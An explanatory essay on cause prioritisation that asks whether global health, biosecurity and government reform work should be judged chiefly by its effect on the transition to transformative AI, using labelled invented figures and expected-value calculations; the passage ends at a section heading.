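# Judging work in other cause areas by its effect on the AI transition

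## The question and where it came from

Donors who want to do as much good as they can have to compare very different kinds of work. Suppose a donor has $10 million and four proposals. A charity would hand out insecticide-treated bed nets where malaria kills children. A public-health group would test patients, travellers and sewage for signs of a new pandemic. A policy institute would help a government reform its civil service so that it hires on merit and keeps its specialists. A laboratory would study how to keep advanced AI systems safe. Ordinarily the donor would ask what each could achieve in its own field, then try to compare results as different as deaths averted and outbreaks caught early. Some philanthropists and researchers think AI is about to change the world so much that the donor should instead rank all four proposals by their effect on how well the arrival of advanced AI goes.

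### Terms

Cause areas are broad problems that donors and workers devote themselves to, such as global health, biosecurity, government reform and AI safety. Any proposal in a cause area rests on a theory of change, the chain of steps that should lead from the work to its intended result. The chain for bed nets is short. The charity buys nets, families sleep under them, mosquitoes infect fewer children, and fewer children die. Civil-service reform has a longer chain, and several of the steps depend on what politicians decide.

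Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) added a more detailed test, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about a change on that scale. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages. Or it could be the main driver of the change, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. None of these requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do everything a person can, though many writers on this question say "AGI" where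 "transformative AI" would serve.

The definition requires a larger change than most people expect. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser found that readers often took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution moved those measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

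The AI transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and societies adjust to it, whether that takes months or decades. What it would mean for the transition to "go well" is less settled. Koehler (2025), who directs the website of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the phrase broadly in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. It includes keeping AI systems under human control, stopping people from using AI to seize power, preventing AI-assisted biological attacks and deciding how to treat AI systems that might have interests of their own. This breadth matters to the donor because the more things could go wrong, the easier it is for a civil-service reformer to find one that a better civil service might prevent.

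The donor has two quantities to estimate. Direct value is the good a project does on its own terms, such as deaths averted by bed nets. Transition value is the good it does by making the AI transition go better, and it is negative if the project makes the transition go worse. In *How does Animal Welfare/Global Health affect AI Safety?*, Hinchcliffe sketches how health work might affect the transition. Better health relieves pressure on governments in poorer countries, which gives them slightly more room to reach peaceful international agreements, and Hinchcliffe thinks a good outcome depends on states being able to coordinate. But healthier populations also supply more people who can build AI systems and make chips, as well as more who can work on safety, so it is debatable whether the overall effect is positive or negative.

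For the AI laboratory the two values are nearly the same, because its purpose is to improve the transition, but it isn't guaranteed a high score. Koehler, who favours this kind of work, writes that it is especially hard to tell which efforts to make AGI go well are effective "or even good". Like the bed-net charity, the laboratory has to show that its work would improve the transition.

### Three claims that people run together

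"Take AI into account" can mean at least three things. An argument for one is often presented as an argument for another, so it helps to give each a name.

The *planning claim* holds that people in every cause area should take AI into account when planning their work. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a post addressed to effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), argues for this claim but explicitly denies that everyone should work on AI safety. Its test is whether a project in global health or animal welfare would still be worth doing if AI reshapes economies and governments over the next 10 to 15 years. One reader applied the idea to pandemics and reasoned that slow projects, such as the wide adoption of germicidal ultraviolet light, would become a lower priority than early-warning systems that could be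 useful soon. Another, who put the chance of AI that can do AI research by itself at 25% by 2040, thought it silly to dismiss every benefit that would come after that date. Both readers are considering how to do biosecurity or health work well given what AI may do. MacAskill (2025) takes the same view in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, where he describes AI as a set of predictions that bear on most things one might care about.

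Coefficient Giving acts on the planning claim. In July 2026 it raised its commitment for the year to charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion. The main reason, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), was that it expected much more money from other donors in later years. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if it arrives safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health giving, so a fixed pot of health money should be granted sooner. AI therefore affected the timing of the grants, but Coefficient Giving still chose them by the good done per dollar. It did roughly halve its bar for health grants as it scaled up, to a year of healthy life for each $100.

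The *one-benefit claim* is that a project's transition value counts alongside its direct value and anything else it achieves. Koehler's case for building the effective altruism movement has this form. Koehler thinks a community of people who reason carefully about doing good would help AI go well, and would also be worth having in case something more pressing than AI turns up.

The *chief-measure claim* is that transition value should be the main standard by which people judge work in any cause area. Hinchcliffe states it most plainly: if someone may build extremely powerful AI within a few years, and if that could affect most of the value of the future, then most of the value of any project lies in its influence on whether AI goes well, "even if that's very slight and indirect". Hinchcliffe then applies the standard to two cause areas unrelated to AI, and leans slightly towards global health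 over animal welfare. Hinchcliffe describes these considerations as very brief and gives no estimates, but the post is useful for showing what the claim commits a person to.

Some invented numbers show how the claims differ. Suppose the donor could score the four proposals in a common unit. The laboratory gets no separate direct value, because that would count the same benefit twice.

| Proposal | Direct value | Transition value | Total |
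|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| Pandemic surveillance | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Civil-service reform | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| AI safety research | 0 | 80 | 80 |

A donor who looks only at direct value buys bed nets. The planning claim might change the first column. If AI seemed likely to produce a cheap, fully effective malaria vaccine in eight years, a twenty-year net programme would lose much of its 100 points, while a programme that finished next year would keep them all. A donor who accepts the one-benefit claim uses the last column and funds surveillance. A donor who accepts the chief-measure claim uses the "transition value" column and funds the laboratory.

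With these figures the chief-measure claim gives bad advice, since it passes over the proposal with the highest total. If every transition value were a hundred times larger, bed nets would score 300 in all, surveillance 5,060, the reform 3,040 and the laboratory 8,000, and ranking by total would give the same order as ranking by transition value alone. The claim therefore assumes that projects differ so much more in transition value than in direct value that the donor can neglect direct value. It also assumes that the differences in transition value can be known, because the donor cannot rank projects by guesses. The one-benefit claim requires neither assumption, and a person can accept both it and the planning claim while thinking the chief-measure claim false. The donor's advisers are making the chief-measure claim, and that is the one in dispute.

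### From the far future to AI

Before this form of argument was applied to AI, longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks, had asked people in other cause areas to justify their work by its remote effects. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) proposes that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. Where that holds, a person can find the best options by looking first at far-future effects. An earlier draft of the paper described short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". The chief-measure claim is close to this view, with "the AI transition" in place of "the far future".

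Global poverty was the obvious test case, and some defenders of work on it accepted that it should be judged by its effect on the far future. *Rethinking longtermism and global development* argues that most of the benefits of economic development come from lasting changes in the path of history rather than from relief for people now alive. Others relied on what they called flow-through effects, a project's indirect and longer-run consequences beyond the benefit it aims at. The forum discussion *Addressing global poverty as a strategy* includes the standard objection that it would be a surprising coincidence if charities people had picked for helping the poor also turned out to be the best for the far future. People who say that their existing work happens to be good for the AI transition now face the same objection.

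The shift in focus from the far future to AI changed the argument in one respect, by shortening the period over which effects have to be traced. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten or twenty years has to trace the effects of a bed net only that far, rather than across centuries as a longtermist did, and most of the people who will make the important decisions are already alive. This makes the question more urgent and easier to pose, though no one has yet shown that it is easier to answer.

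*How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes how 80,000 Hours moved its attention from global poverty to factory farming, and then to future generations and the catastrophes that could cut them off. The organisation had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016 while continuing to advise on many others. In March 2025, its staff announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that they would put their active effort into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. They thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, though far from guaranteed, and that people could still influence the transition before laws and norms became fixed.

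Existing articles on other subjects stayed online, and the job board kept listing roles outside AI but set a higher bar for them. New research into careers in non-AI fields more or less stopped. The staff acknowledged that those fields would be more neglected as a result, and suggested that someone else might found an organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. They decided what to publish by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" and rejected the alternative, "How AI-related is it?" This meant they could publish an article on biosecurity and turn down one about AI.

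This decision applies the chief-measure claim within one organisation, but it supports the general claim less than it may seem to. The staff made it partly because they had too few researchers to cover AI safety well and wanted to do that first. They called the decision a bet, and said they still did not think that everyone who wants an impactful career should work on AI. They argued that AI was the most pressing problem and that their own hours would do the most good there, but they did not argue that bed nets owe most of their value to AI. Someone could accept their argument and still value bed nets entirely by the deaths they avert. In its current strategy page, 80,000 Hours (2026) keeps the focus on AI and says that this would change if the staff no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

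### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Expectations about AI have changed a great deal since 2016, when Karnofsky would say only that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%. 80,000 Hours now thinks it likely that AI will be able to do the most economically valuable cognitive work by 2040, a date it calls conservative, and potentially much sooner. The AI boom is also producing donors. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, listed its shares in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) estimates that a few days later the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching of those pledges were worth about $144 billion in total. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their own equity, about $112 billion at the offer price, though the promise is not binding. Little of this money is available yet. *Anthropic's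 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Charities from global health to animal welfare are already preparing to ask for some of the money.

People now argue publicly about this kind of choice, with real money at stake. When Coefficient Giving announced its $1 billion for health, Dalva objected on an effective altruism forum that over ten years the money would do more good in AI, biosecurity or the defence of American democracy. Others replied that the funder was increasing its budgets in every category, so the health grants took little away from the rest, and Dalva conceded that this removed much of the objection. That reply is fair for a funder whose resources are growing that fast, but a donor with $10 million still has to give up one proposal to fund another.

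## The argument that AI outcomes should decide the value of other work

The chief-measure claim needs an argument behind it, because nobody would ordinarily judge a malaria charity by what it does for AI. Two critics have written that argument out step by step. Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, kept hearing people outside AI say that its arrival had made their own projects pointless. They reconstructed the reasoning as three premises:

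1. The AI transition is a bottleneck. The value of the future passes through it, and other cause areas have no significant effect on the future by any other path.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the transition go well.
3. The only effective way to make it go well is direct work on AI, such as safety research.

These claims imply that direct work on AI is the only effective work. The two authors concede that this conclusion is stronger than many people would defend, and that "effective" is vague. It could mean cost-effective, tractable, or likely to make a difference.

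Only the third premise rules out other fields. Without it, the conclusion is that work in any field is effective if it makes the transition go better. A civil-service reformer or a malaria charity could then qualify, but only by improving the transition. This is the strictest form of the chief-measure claim. Hinchcliffe holds a version with "mostly" in place of "only".

The softer version has a gap. Even if most of the value of the future depends on how the transition goes, it doesn't follow that most of the value of a bed-net programme does, because the programme may have no influence on AI. A project's transition value is the size of the stake multiplied by the change the project makes to the odds, so a project that doesn't change the odds has no transition value, however large the stake. Supporters reply that the stake is so large that a tiny change is enough. That may be right, but it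 is a further claim about each project that doesn't follow from the premises.

### One event or many

People reach the first premise in different ways. Some expect a superintelligent AI that shares human aims to cure malaria and end factory farming, which would make present work on either unnecessary. Others expect a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers did not intend, to kill everyone, which would make the same work futile. Together, these views imply that work on other causes is not worth doing, however AI turns out.

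The dilemma assumes a single decisive event with two possible results. Clatterbuck and the co-author think it more realistic to expect many events, at different times and in different countries, with different effects. They give the example of a researcher studying how to build up health services in a poorer country. The research is probably useless if AI transforms conditions there next year, but it may do a great deal of good first if the change takes twenty years.

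They grant that few people now doubt that transformative AI will be built, but they doubt that social, political and economic structures will follow quickly. Rapid progress in AI capabilities is therefore weaker evidence against their view than one might expect. It would count much more against them if hospitals, farms and legislatures were changing as fast as AI systems. They can also draw on the Industrial Revolution, which sets the scale for transformative AI. People who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before it reached their countries changed the industrial world that followed without changing how industrialisation itself happened. Work can therefore improve the world that follows a great transition without affecting the transition itself.

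The essay takes its historical warning from Bertrand Russell's prediction about nuclear weapons. Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, the twentieth century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, a return to barbarism by a much-reduced population, or a single world government holding all the major weapons. Clatterbuck and the co-author date the prediction to 1951, while UnHerd (2021) dates it to 1950. Russell saw the bomb much as AI is seen in the first premise, as something that every possible future had to pass through. None of the three outcomes occurred, and conventional arms, ordinary diplomacy and international agreements made before the bomb continued to matter after it.

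A single failed forecast is weak evidence about another technology, and Russell's nearly came true. The explanations UnHerd offers include deterrence and the difficulty of building an arsenal, but also Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of an American attack was a false alarm. Someone who thinks the world was lucky will take little comfort from Russell's mistake. AI also differs from the bomb in that it might do the work of scientists and officials, and so affect every field directly. Still, the example shows that an intelligent person can be right that a technology is enormously dangerous but wrong that everything else depends on it.

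A milder argument also supports the first premise. On this view, AI will disrupt laws, markets and politics so thoroughly that no present plan can be relied on, so charities should save their money and wait. Clatterbuck and the co-author answer that a field that stops work loses its experts and may have nobody left to help when the disruption comes. They add that if nobody can tell whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out, leaving the original plan as the best option. The same uncertainty would also make work on AI itself unreliable.

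### Good done before the transition, or without one

Even a complete bottleneck would leave two kinds of value unaffected. The first is the good that people receive before the transition. A child saved by an insecticide-treated net has benefited whatever happens in 2040. A net lasts about three years, so a donor who buys nets today needs to worry about AI only if it will transform malaria control, or end the world, within about that time. How much to discount longer-lasting work because it may become obsolete is a separate question.

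Work in other cause areas can also do good in worlds where the AI transition turns out mild or late. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at one in ten. Even if that catastrophe came at once and wiped out everything a health programme would have achieved, a one-in-ten chance of it would reduce the programme's expected value by only a tenth. Someone would have to think catastrophe both near and almost certain to conclude that the programme has almost no expected value. MacAskill expects AI to change a huge amount within ten years, but in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* he still sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI won't arrive in that time. Spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate, and progress would probably slow once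 that growth stops.

A supporter of the second premise might say that donors should plan for early, dangerous scenarios anyway, because effort achieves the most there. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each AGI date from how much a given strategy would achieve if that date were right. People who make this reply tend to merge the two. MacAskill doubts that a strategy always achieves more if AGI comes early. If it comes later, movements have more time to grow and people have more time to learn what helps. A very early transition would probably be chaotic and so harder to steer, and the future that followed might be worth less even if humanity survived.

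The second premise is therefore false as worded, since some effective work has nothing to do with the transition. A supporter can instead argue that the good done outside the transition is real but tiny compared with the good of improving it. Showing that the transition is a bottleneck isn't enough to establish that difference in size.

### Other ways to improve the transition

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Clatterbuck and a co-author point out that AI could lock in present moral views for a very long time, in which case it matters what those views are. If AI systems learn from human writing, then ordinary animal-welfare work, such as research on what animals feel and campaigns that change how people regard them, may affect how animals fare under AI. A biosecurity programme can build surveillance and habits of cooperation that governments might use in an AI crisis. More speculatively,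 countries with a stable climate and secure resources may be less hostile to one another while they negotiate over AI.

These mechanisms are plausible, and the essay claims no more than that. It says that the causal links need more work, and it doesn't suggest that pandemic surveillance is the best way to prepare for AI. One real example would be enough to show that the third premise is false, but showing that a donor should fund that example would also require an estimate of the size of its effect.

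Direct work on AI should be judged by its effect on the transition too. If the transition is as unpredictable as the first premise supposes, it is hard to know which safety projects will help, and some may do harm. According to the essay, people worried about AI risk founded and funded some of the efforts that sped up AI development, and their fears plausibly made the danger greater and brought it closer. A person can therefore accept that everything depends on AI and still conclude that a particular AI project is worse than doing nothing.

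A calculation in a discussion of MacAskill's memo shows why even a pessimist about AI might want more than one kind of work. AI may take over, and if it doesn't, people may still waste the opportunity, for example by letting a small group seize power. The expected value of the future is the share that remains after the first risk multiplied by the share that remains after the second.

| Loss at each hurdle | No further work | Eliminate takeover risk | Halve both losses |
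|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover 90%, later failure 90% | 1% | 10% | 30.25% |
| Takeover 90%, later loss 50% | 5% | 50% | 41.25% |

The figures are percentages of the best achievable future. In the first row, halving both losses leaves 55% at each hurdle, and 0.55 × 0.55 is 30.25%, about three times what completely solving takeover would achieve. A reader of the memo raised this case, and MacAskill replied with the one in the second row, where solving takeover achieves more. But MacAskill also thought it would probably be easier to halve two problems than to solve one completely. The table supports work on what happens after AI systems are under control, but it doesn't support bed nets unless someone can say which hurdle they lower.

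### Undercutting and outweighing

AI can count against a project in two ways. It undercuts the project if it removes the project's value, as a cheap and perfect malaria vaccine would undercut bed nets. It outweighs the project if the project keeps its value but AI work is worth more. Clatterbuck and a co-author wrote their essay to refute undercutting, and they state that they won't compare AI with other causes overall. The first objection from readers was that they had answered the wrong argument. The commenter agreed that most other work was about as valuable as before, but thought this hardly mattered because the main reason people give for working on AI is that it is far more important.

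Clatterbuck agreed that the essay's question would be unimportant if AI always outweighed other projects and never undercut them, but doubted that this was generally the case. The commenter replied that AI obviously undercuts some projects but could still outweigh almost all of them, and that the essay gave no strong reason to think otherwise. The commenter then asked whether Clatterbuck thought that AI mattered less than people supposed, or that it made other work more valuable.

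Clatterbuck thought that some very large projects on factory farming or climate change might be as valuable as AI work, and that other projects become more valuable because of AI. For example, restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons is a fair idea while lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping would-be attackers, but it becomes much more important if AI gives them that knowledge. The commenter remained sceptical, expecting that a project chosen without AI in mind would seldom look much better once AI was considered.

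The commenter's argument is stronger on the question of what to fund. The essay shows that health and animal work keep much of their value, but a donor with $10 million also has to know what else the money could do. Clatterbuck's examples do show that AI can raise the value of other work as well as lower it. When another reader suggested that AI might cut the value of other causes by 50 to 90%, Clatterbuck declined to replace one blanket rule with a milder one and asked for a separate estimate for each project.

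In the invented scores for the donor's four proposals, the bed nets total 102 and the laboratory 80. If AI removed 70% of the nets' direct value, their total would fall to 32, below the laboratory's. With transition values a hundred times larger, the laboratory would score far higher even if AI did not undercut the nets at all. A partial loss of value matters when the options are within a few multiples of one another, but supporters of the chief-measure claim think they are usually much further apart.

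### How far people take it

The most demanding position is that nearly all longtermists who put impact first should work on AI. One forum post defends it by arguing that a superintelligence would be either ruinous or extraordinarily useful, since an aligned one could speed up the growth of whatever people value. A slightly higher growth rate, begun early, makes a vast difference later. The post rejects spreading effort across causes, arguing that the returns to AI work are so high that they would still exceed those of other causes even as they diminished.

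But it counts a very broad range of activities as AI work, including building political influence, earning money to give away, writing realistic fiction about AI and studying what makes people altruistic. Counting all of these comes close to dropping the third premise. A commenter who accepted its view of AI's importance still objected that someone well suited to preventing nuclear war might do more good by working on that, because humanity has to survive long enough to build AI safely. The reply was that no other danger was likely to kill literally everyone. Much of the argument therefore depends on estimates of other risks, particularly on whether civilisation would recover from a collapse.

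MacAskill's October 2025 memo, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, proposes what it calls a third way for the effective altruism movement, which is to take on the whole task of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well. That task includes work on the character and welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, AI-assisted coups, and the governance of space. The proposal is an alternative to two views MacAskill had heard from people he met: that the movement had done its job by noticing AI early and could now fade away, and that it should return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

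MacAskill suggests rough figures for how the movement would divide its effort. At least 30% of what it teaches would cover causes outside AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare and global health. About half of its public online debate would be about the AI transition. About 15% of people would work mainly on the newer causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He bases these figures on his judgement of where effort is scarce, not on a model.

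MacAskill's proposal broadens the third premise differently from Clatterbuck's essay. Most of the causes it adds concern AI, but not how to keep it under control, whereas the essay's examples are existing work in other fields. MacAskill also denies wanting everyone to go "all in", and he keeps global health and factory farming on the list without requiring that either be justified by its effect on AI. He is therefore arguing for giving the transition much more attention, and a donor could follow his memo while rejecting the claim that other work should be judged chiefly by its effect on the transition.

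A reader answered that the movement's success also depends on people doing what they already know how to do, and cited the $310 million GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill welcomed the achievement but replied that doing a lot of good is different from doing the most good. He argued that having the wrong priorities loses a meaningful part of the possible benefit, and that it would be surprising if the priorities that were right before the transition were still right during it.

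Others prefer a portfolio. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations among health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, including those from AI. Its staff argue that putting everything into one cause would require extreme confidence about moral values, risk and the effects of one's actions. Their model allocates $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as that fund receives more money, so another fund can overtake the leader. It also reduces the scores of funds that don't address AI risk, to allow for the chance that an AI catastrophe cuts their benefits short. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round paid out more than $700,000.

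The model compares AI work with health work, but at its launch it scored health funds by years of life, illness averted and income, and gave them no credit for helping with the AI transition. The staff said they might later add effects of one cause on another. A critic worried that the research team favoured animal welfare and catastrophic risks, which could bias the hundreds of judgements in such a model. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that no organisation in the movement was unbiased, and that publishing the assumptions let critics identify the ones they thought were wrong.

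Worldview diversification is a related policy with a different rationale. A funder puts serious money behind each worldview that seems plausible, where a worldview is a set of values and beliefs that leads to its own ranking of causes. Karnofsky (2016), in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, starts from questions that a funder can't settle, such as whether a chicken matters hardly at all or at least 1 to 10% as much as a person. Funders take the best opportunities in each cause first, so later millions in any one cause buy less. A funder that keeps experts in several fields can also change course if it learns more. *Worldview Diversification* also gives the case against the policy, which is that with perfect information a funder might find one worldview far better than the rest, and should then put all its resources there.

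Under this policy, a funder can apply the chief-measure claim to one share of its budget without applying it to the whole. For example, in October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that any shares it acquired through its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies would normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Diversity among funders also limits the damage from mistakes. *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* warns that when one funder with one way of thinking supplies most of the money, a single mistake of method or philosophy affects everything it pays for. If every cause area judged its work by transition value and that standard was wrong, the mistake would affect all of them.

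### Health as an end in itself

Some people will reject the claim that AI outcomes should be the chief measure of other work, even if they don't dispute any of the estimates. They object that a child's recovery from malaria matters because of what it means for the child, and that ranking it by its usefulness to AI policy treats the child's health as a means to something else.

A supporter can answer part of this objection. They can agree that health is good in itself and still argue that a safe transition protects the health and lives of far more people, who also matter in themselves. They can add that a donor who funds the laboratory leaves some children without nets, as every donor leaves some people unhelped, but doesn't use those children the way a doctor who experimented on them would.

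The answer is weaker when donors apply the standard inside global health. Two clinics might each save a thousand lives for the same money, one in a poor country with no AI industry and the other in a country whose government will help write the rules for AI. A donor who used transition value as the chief measure would prefer the second clinic, and might prefer it even if it saved far fewer people. Hinchcliffe also observes that healthier populations supply more people to build AI. If that effect made the transition more dangerous and outweighed the helpful effects, the same donor would have to count saving those lives as a harm. Someone who holds the one-benefit claim would also count the lives themselves as a benefit to weigh against that harm.

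Better modelling can't settle this disagreement. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that its model must give every option a single number, and that duty-based moral theories don't score options this way, so the model can only approximate what they would recommend. Clatterbuck and the co-author observe that, for someone whose values can't be exchanged for one another, larger benefits later don't make up for relief withheld now. According to McMaster University's *Volume 24 Quotations*, Russell distrusted long calculations that justify inflicting a certain evil today for a doubtful future benefit. A donor who passes over bed nets inflicts nothing, so Russell's objection doesn't rule out that choice, but the donor still gives up a nearly certain benefit for one that may never arrive.

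## How to estimate an indirect effect on the AI transition

A donor who gives up a nearly certain benefit for a doubtful one should at least try to work out how large the doubtful one might be. The sum is short:

*total value = direct value + (Δp × W)*

Here Δp ("delta p") is the change a project makes to the probability of a good transition, and W is how much better a good transition would be than a bad one. Their product is the project's transition value. The formula allows for only two outcomes, which are enough to show the difficulties. Someone who expects several, such as extinction, a permanent dictatorship and a free and prosperous world, can multiply the change in each outcome's probability by its value and add up the results.

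An AI safety laboratory tries to lower the probability of catastrophe directly, while civil-service reform has to do it in at least two steps. To estimate the reform's Δp, the donor multiplies how much it raises the chance that a government responds competently to an AI crisis by how much a competent response lowers the chance of catastrophe. In practice there may be many more steps, each of which can fail.

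### Risk factors and security factors

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord supplied terms for the middle step. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one by itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that *The Precipice* also counts conditions that leave people less able to respond to a danger as risk factors. A security factor is a condition that lowers the chance of catastrophe. Ord tentatively gives better education as an example in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

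To measure a risk factor, Ord imagines a button that would remove it for the next hundred years. The factor's contribution is the difference between two probabilities:

*contribution of F = P(X, with F as it is now) − P(X, with F removed)*

Ord guesses that removing the threat of war between great powers would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk this century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the threat of such a war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. Because this is an amount of risk, a donor can compare it directly with the risk from an asteroid, which Ord puts far below 1%. He observes that people worried about extinction tend to see an asteroid researcher as one of their own, but not someone trying to calm relations between China and America, even though his figures imply that the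 second person is working on a larger source of risk.

*Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares great-power conflict to tobacco, which kills people through many diseases. War can lead to nuclear winter and mass starvation, but it also makes countries more willing to take risks to develop a technology first. Tse's example is India, which started a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. War, or the fear of it, could make the AI transition worse by causing a similar rush to build advanced AI.

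The contributions of different factors overlap, so a donor can't add them up. If countries had already agreed to stop racing one another to build AI, removing the threat of war would reduce the risk by less than it would today.

A factor's contribution to risk is also a poor guide to what one grant can do, because no single grant can eliminate the factor. A programme that reduced the threat of great-power war by a thousandth would, if the effect were proportional, lower total risk by about 1 in 60,000. When Ord explained the idea to 80,000 Hours, he warned that a factor may be very large, but if almost everything affects it, any one project will make only a very small contribution. He feared that people who cared about extinction would end up doing generic good works that plenty of others already support, perhaps because they had wanted to do them all along.

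He was also wary of stories in which two disasters combine. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. An indirect effect is more likely to be large when it acts on a danger that is already large. If the strain of climate change on governments raised the risk from AI by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, it would add one percentage point. The same proportional increase in a risk of 1 in 10,000 would add only 0.001 percentage points.

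### A worked comparison

Suppose the donor has $100 million, which gives rounder results than $10 million. The figures below for the effects of the reform and the AI work are invented, and only the cost of bed nets is based on evidence.

The percentage-point figures in this example are invented. The reform raises the chance of a competent government response by 0.1 percentage points. A competent response cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 2 percentage points. Direct AI work cuts the same risk by 0.01 percentage points. About 8 billion people are alive today.

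| Use of $100 million | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI work | 0.0001 (invented) × 8 billion | 800,000 |
| Civil-service reform | 0.001 (invented) × 0.02 (invented) × 8 billion | 160,000 |
| Bed nets | $100 million ÷ $5,000 | 20,000 |

The $5,000 is a fair round figure. According to *Our Top Charities*, the nets GiveWell funded through the Against Malaria Foundation from 2022 to 2024 cost an average of $5,500 per life saved. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a newer grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. $100 million would save about 18,000 lives at the first price and 24,000 at the second.

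The other two rows use "expected lives" in a different sense. If the reform works as supposed, it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and saving everyone, and otherwise it saves nobody by this route. That difference will matter to some donors and not to others, but the calculation doesn't account for it. The calculation also gives every life the same weight, regardless of age. Counting years of life instead would favor the nets, because they mostly save young children.

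The 2-point cut also depends on how large the risk from AI is. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, as Ord estimated, the cut means that a competent government would remove a fifth of it. If the risk is 1%, removing a fifth would cut it by only 0.2 points, and the reform would save 16,000 expected lives instead of 160,000. Someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous must therefore lower their estimates of both the reform's value and the laboratory's.

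Distributing bed nets also affects the AI transition. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a programme improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by one in ten million. That adds 800 expected lives to the 20,000 it saves directly, a gain of 4%. If the effect is equally large but harmful, the programme loses 800. Either way, the donor can nearly ignore it. The effect would match the nets' direct value only if the programme changed the odds by 2.5 in a million, which is 25 times the invented figure.

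The table omits the reform's direct value, although a better civil service presumably also runs better schools and clinics. Including it would make little difference while the transition value is 160,000.

### Doubt about direction

So far the reform can only help. But a government that hires able people and carries out its plans may use those abilities to build dangerous AI faster, or to control its own citizens with it. Suppose the donor thinks the reform helps with 55% probability and does equal harm with 45% (both invented). The expected result is

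*(0.55 × 160,000) − (0.45 × 160,000) = 16,000 lives,*

which is below the bed nets. The donor has not changed any opinion about how much governments matter, only become less sure which way the effect goes, and nine-tenths of the value has gone.

Small changes in the estimates can now reverse the ranking. With a 57% chance of helping, the reform would be worth 22,400 lives and would beat the nets again, yet hardly anyone can tell a 55% chance from a 57% chance on a question like this. The reform's direct value also matters again. If better schools and clinics were worth 5,000 lives, they would raise the reform's total at 55% to 21,000 and put it narrowly ahead.

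The harm and benefit may differ in size. If the harm from the reform going wrong were only half the benefit from it going right, the result would be 52,000 lives. A donor should therefore estimate the two separately rather than estimate the benefit and discount it for caution, because a modest discount can make a project less attractive but can never show that it is harmful.

The same doubt applies to direct AI work. With the same 55% chance of helping and 45% chance of equal harm, its 800,000 expected lives fall to 80,000. That is still four times the figure for nets, but half the figure for the reform if the donor were sure that the reform helps. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older analysis published this July, NunoSempere (2026) doubts that the AI safety community's overall effect has been positive, partly because people close to it helped found AI companies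 that have attracted less scrupulous imitators. NunoSempere suggests that a donor could keep to research with little potential for harm, or accept that some grants will do damage and lower their expected value accordingly. The world may also have already noticed AI, in which case further attention does little extra harm.

A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* proposed adding two numbers to a model of such careers: the chance that safety work is bad, and the increase in risk each time the number of staff doubles. Another commenter thought it more important to have a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. The second commenter's advice is also sound for the reformer. The donor can't act on a bare 45%. If they can say how the harm would happen, perhaps through a security ministry that gains the most from better hiring, they may be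 able to fund the reform in other ministries instead. *Democratising Risk* calls the general danger "response risk", the chance that experts on catastrophe recommend something that does more harm than good.

### The price of the next unit of risk

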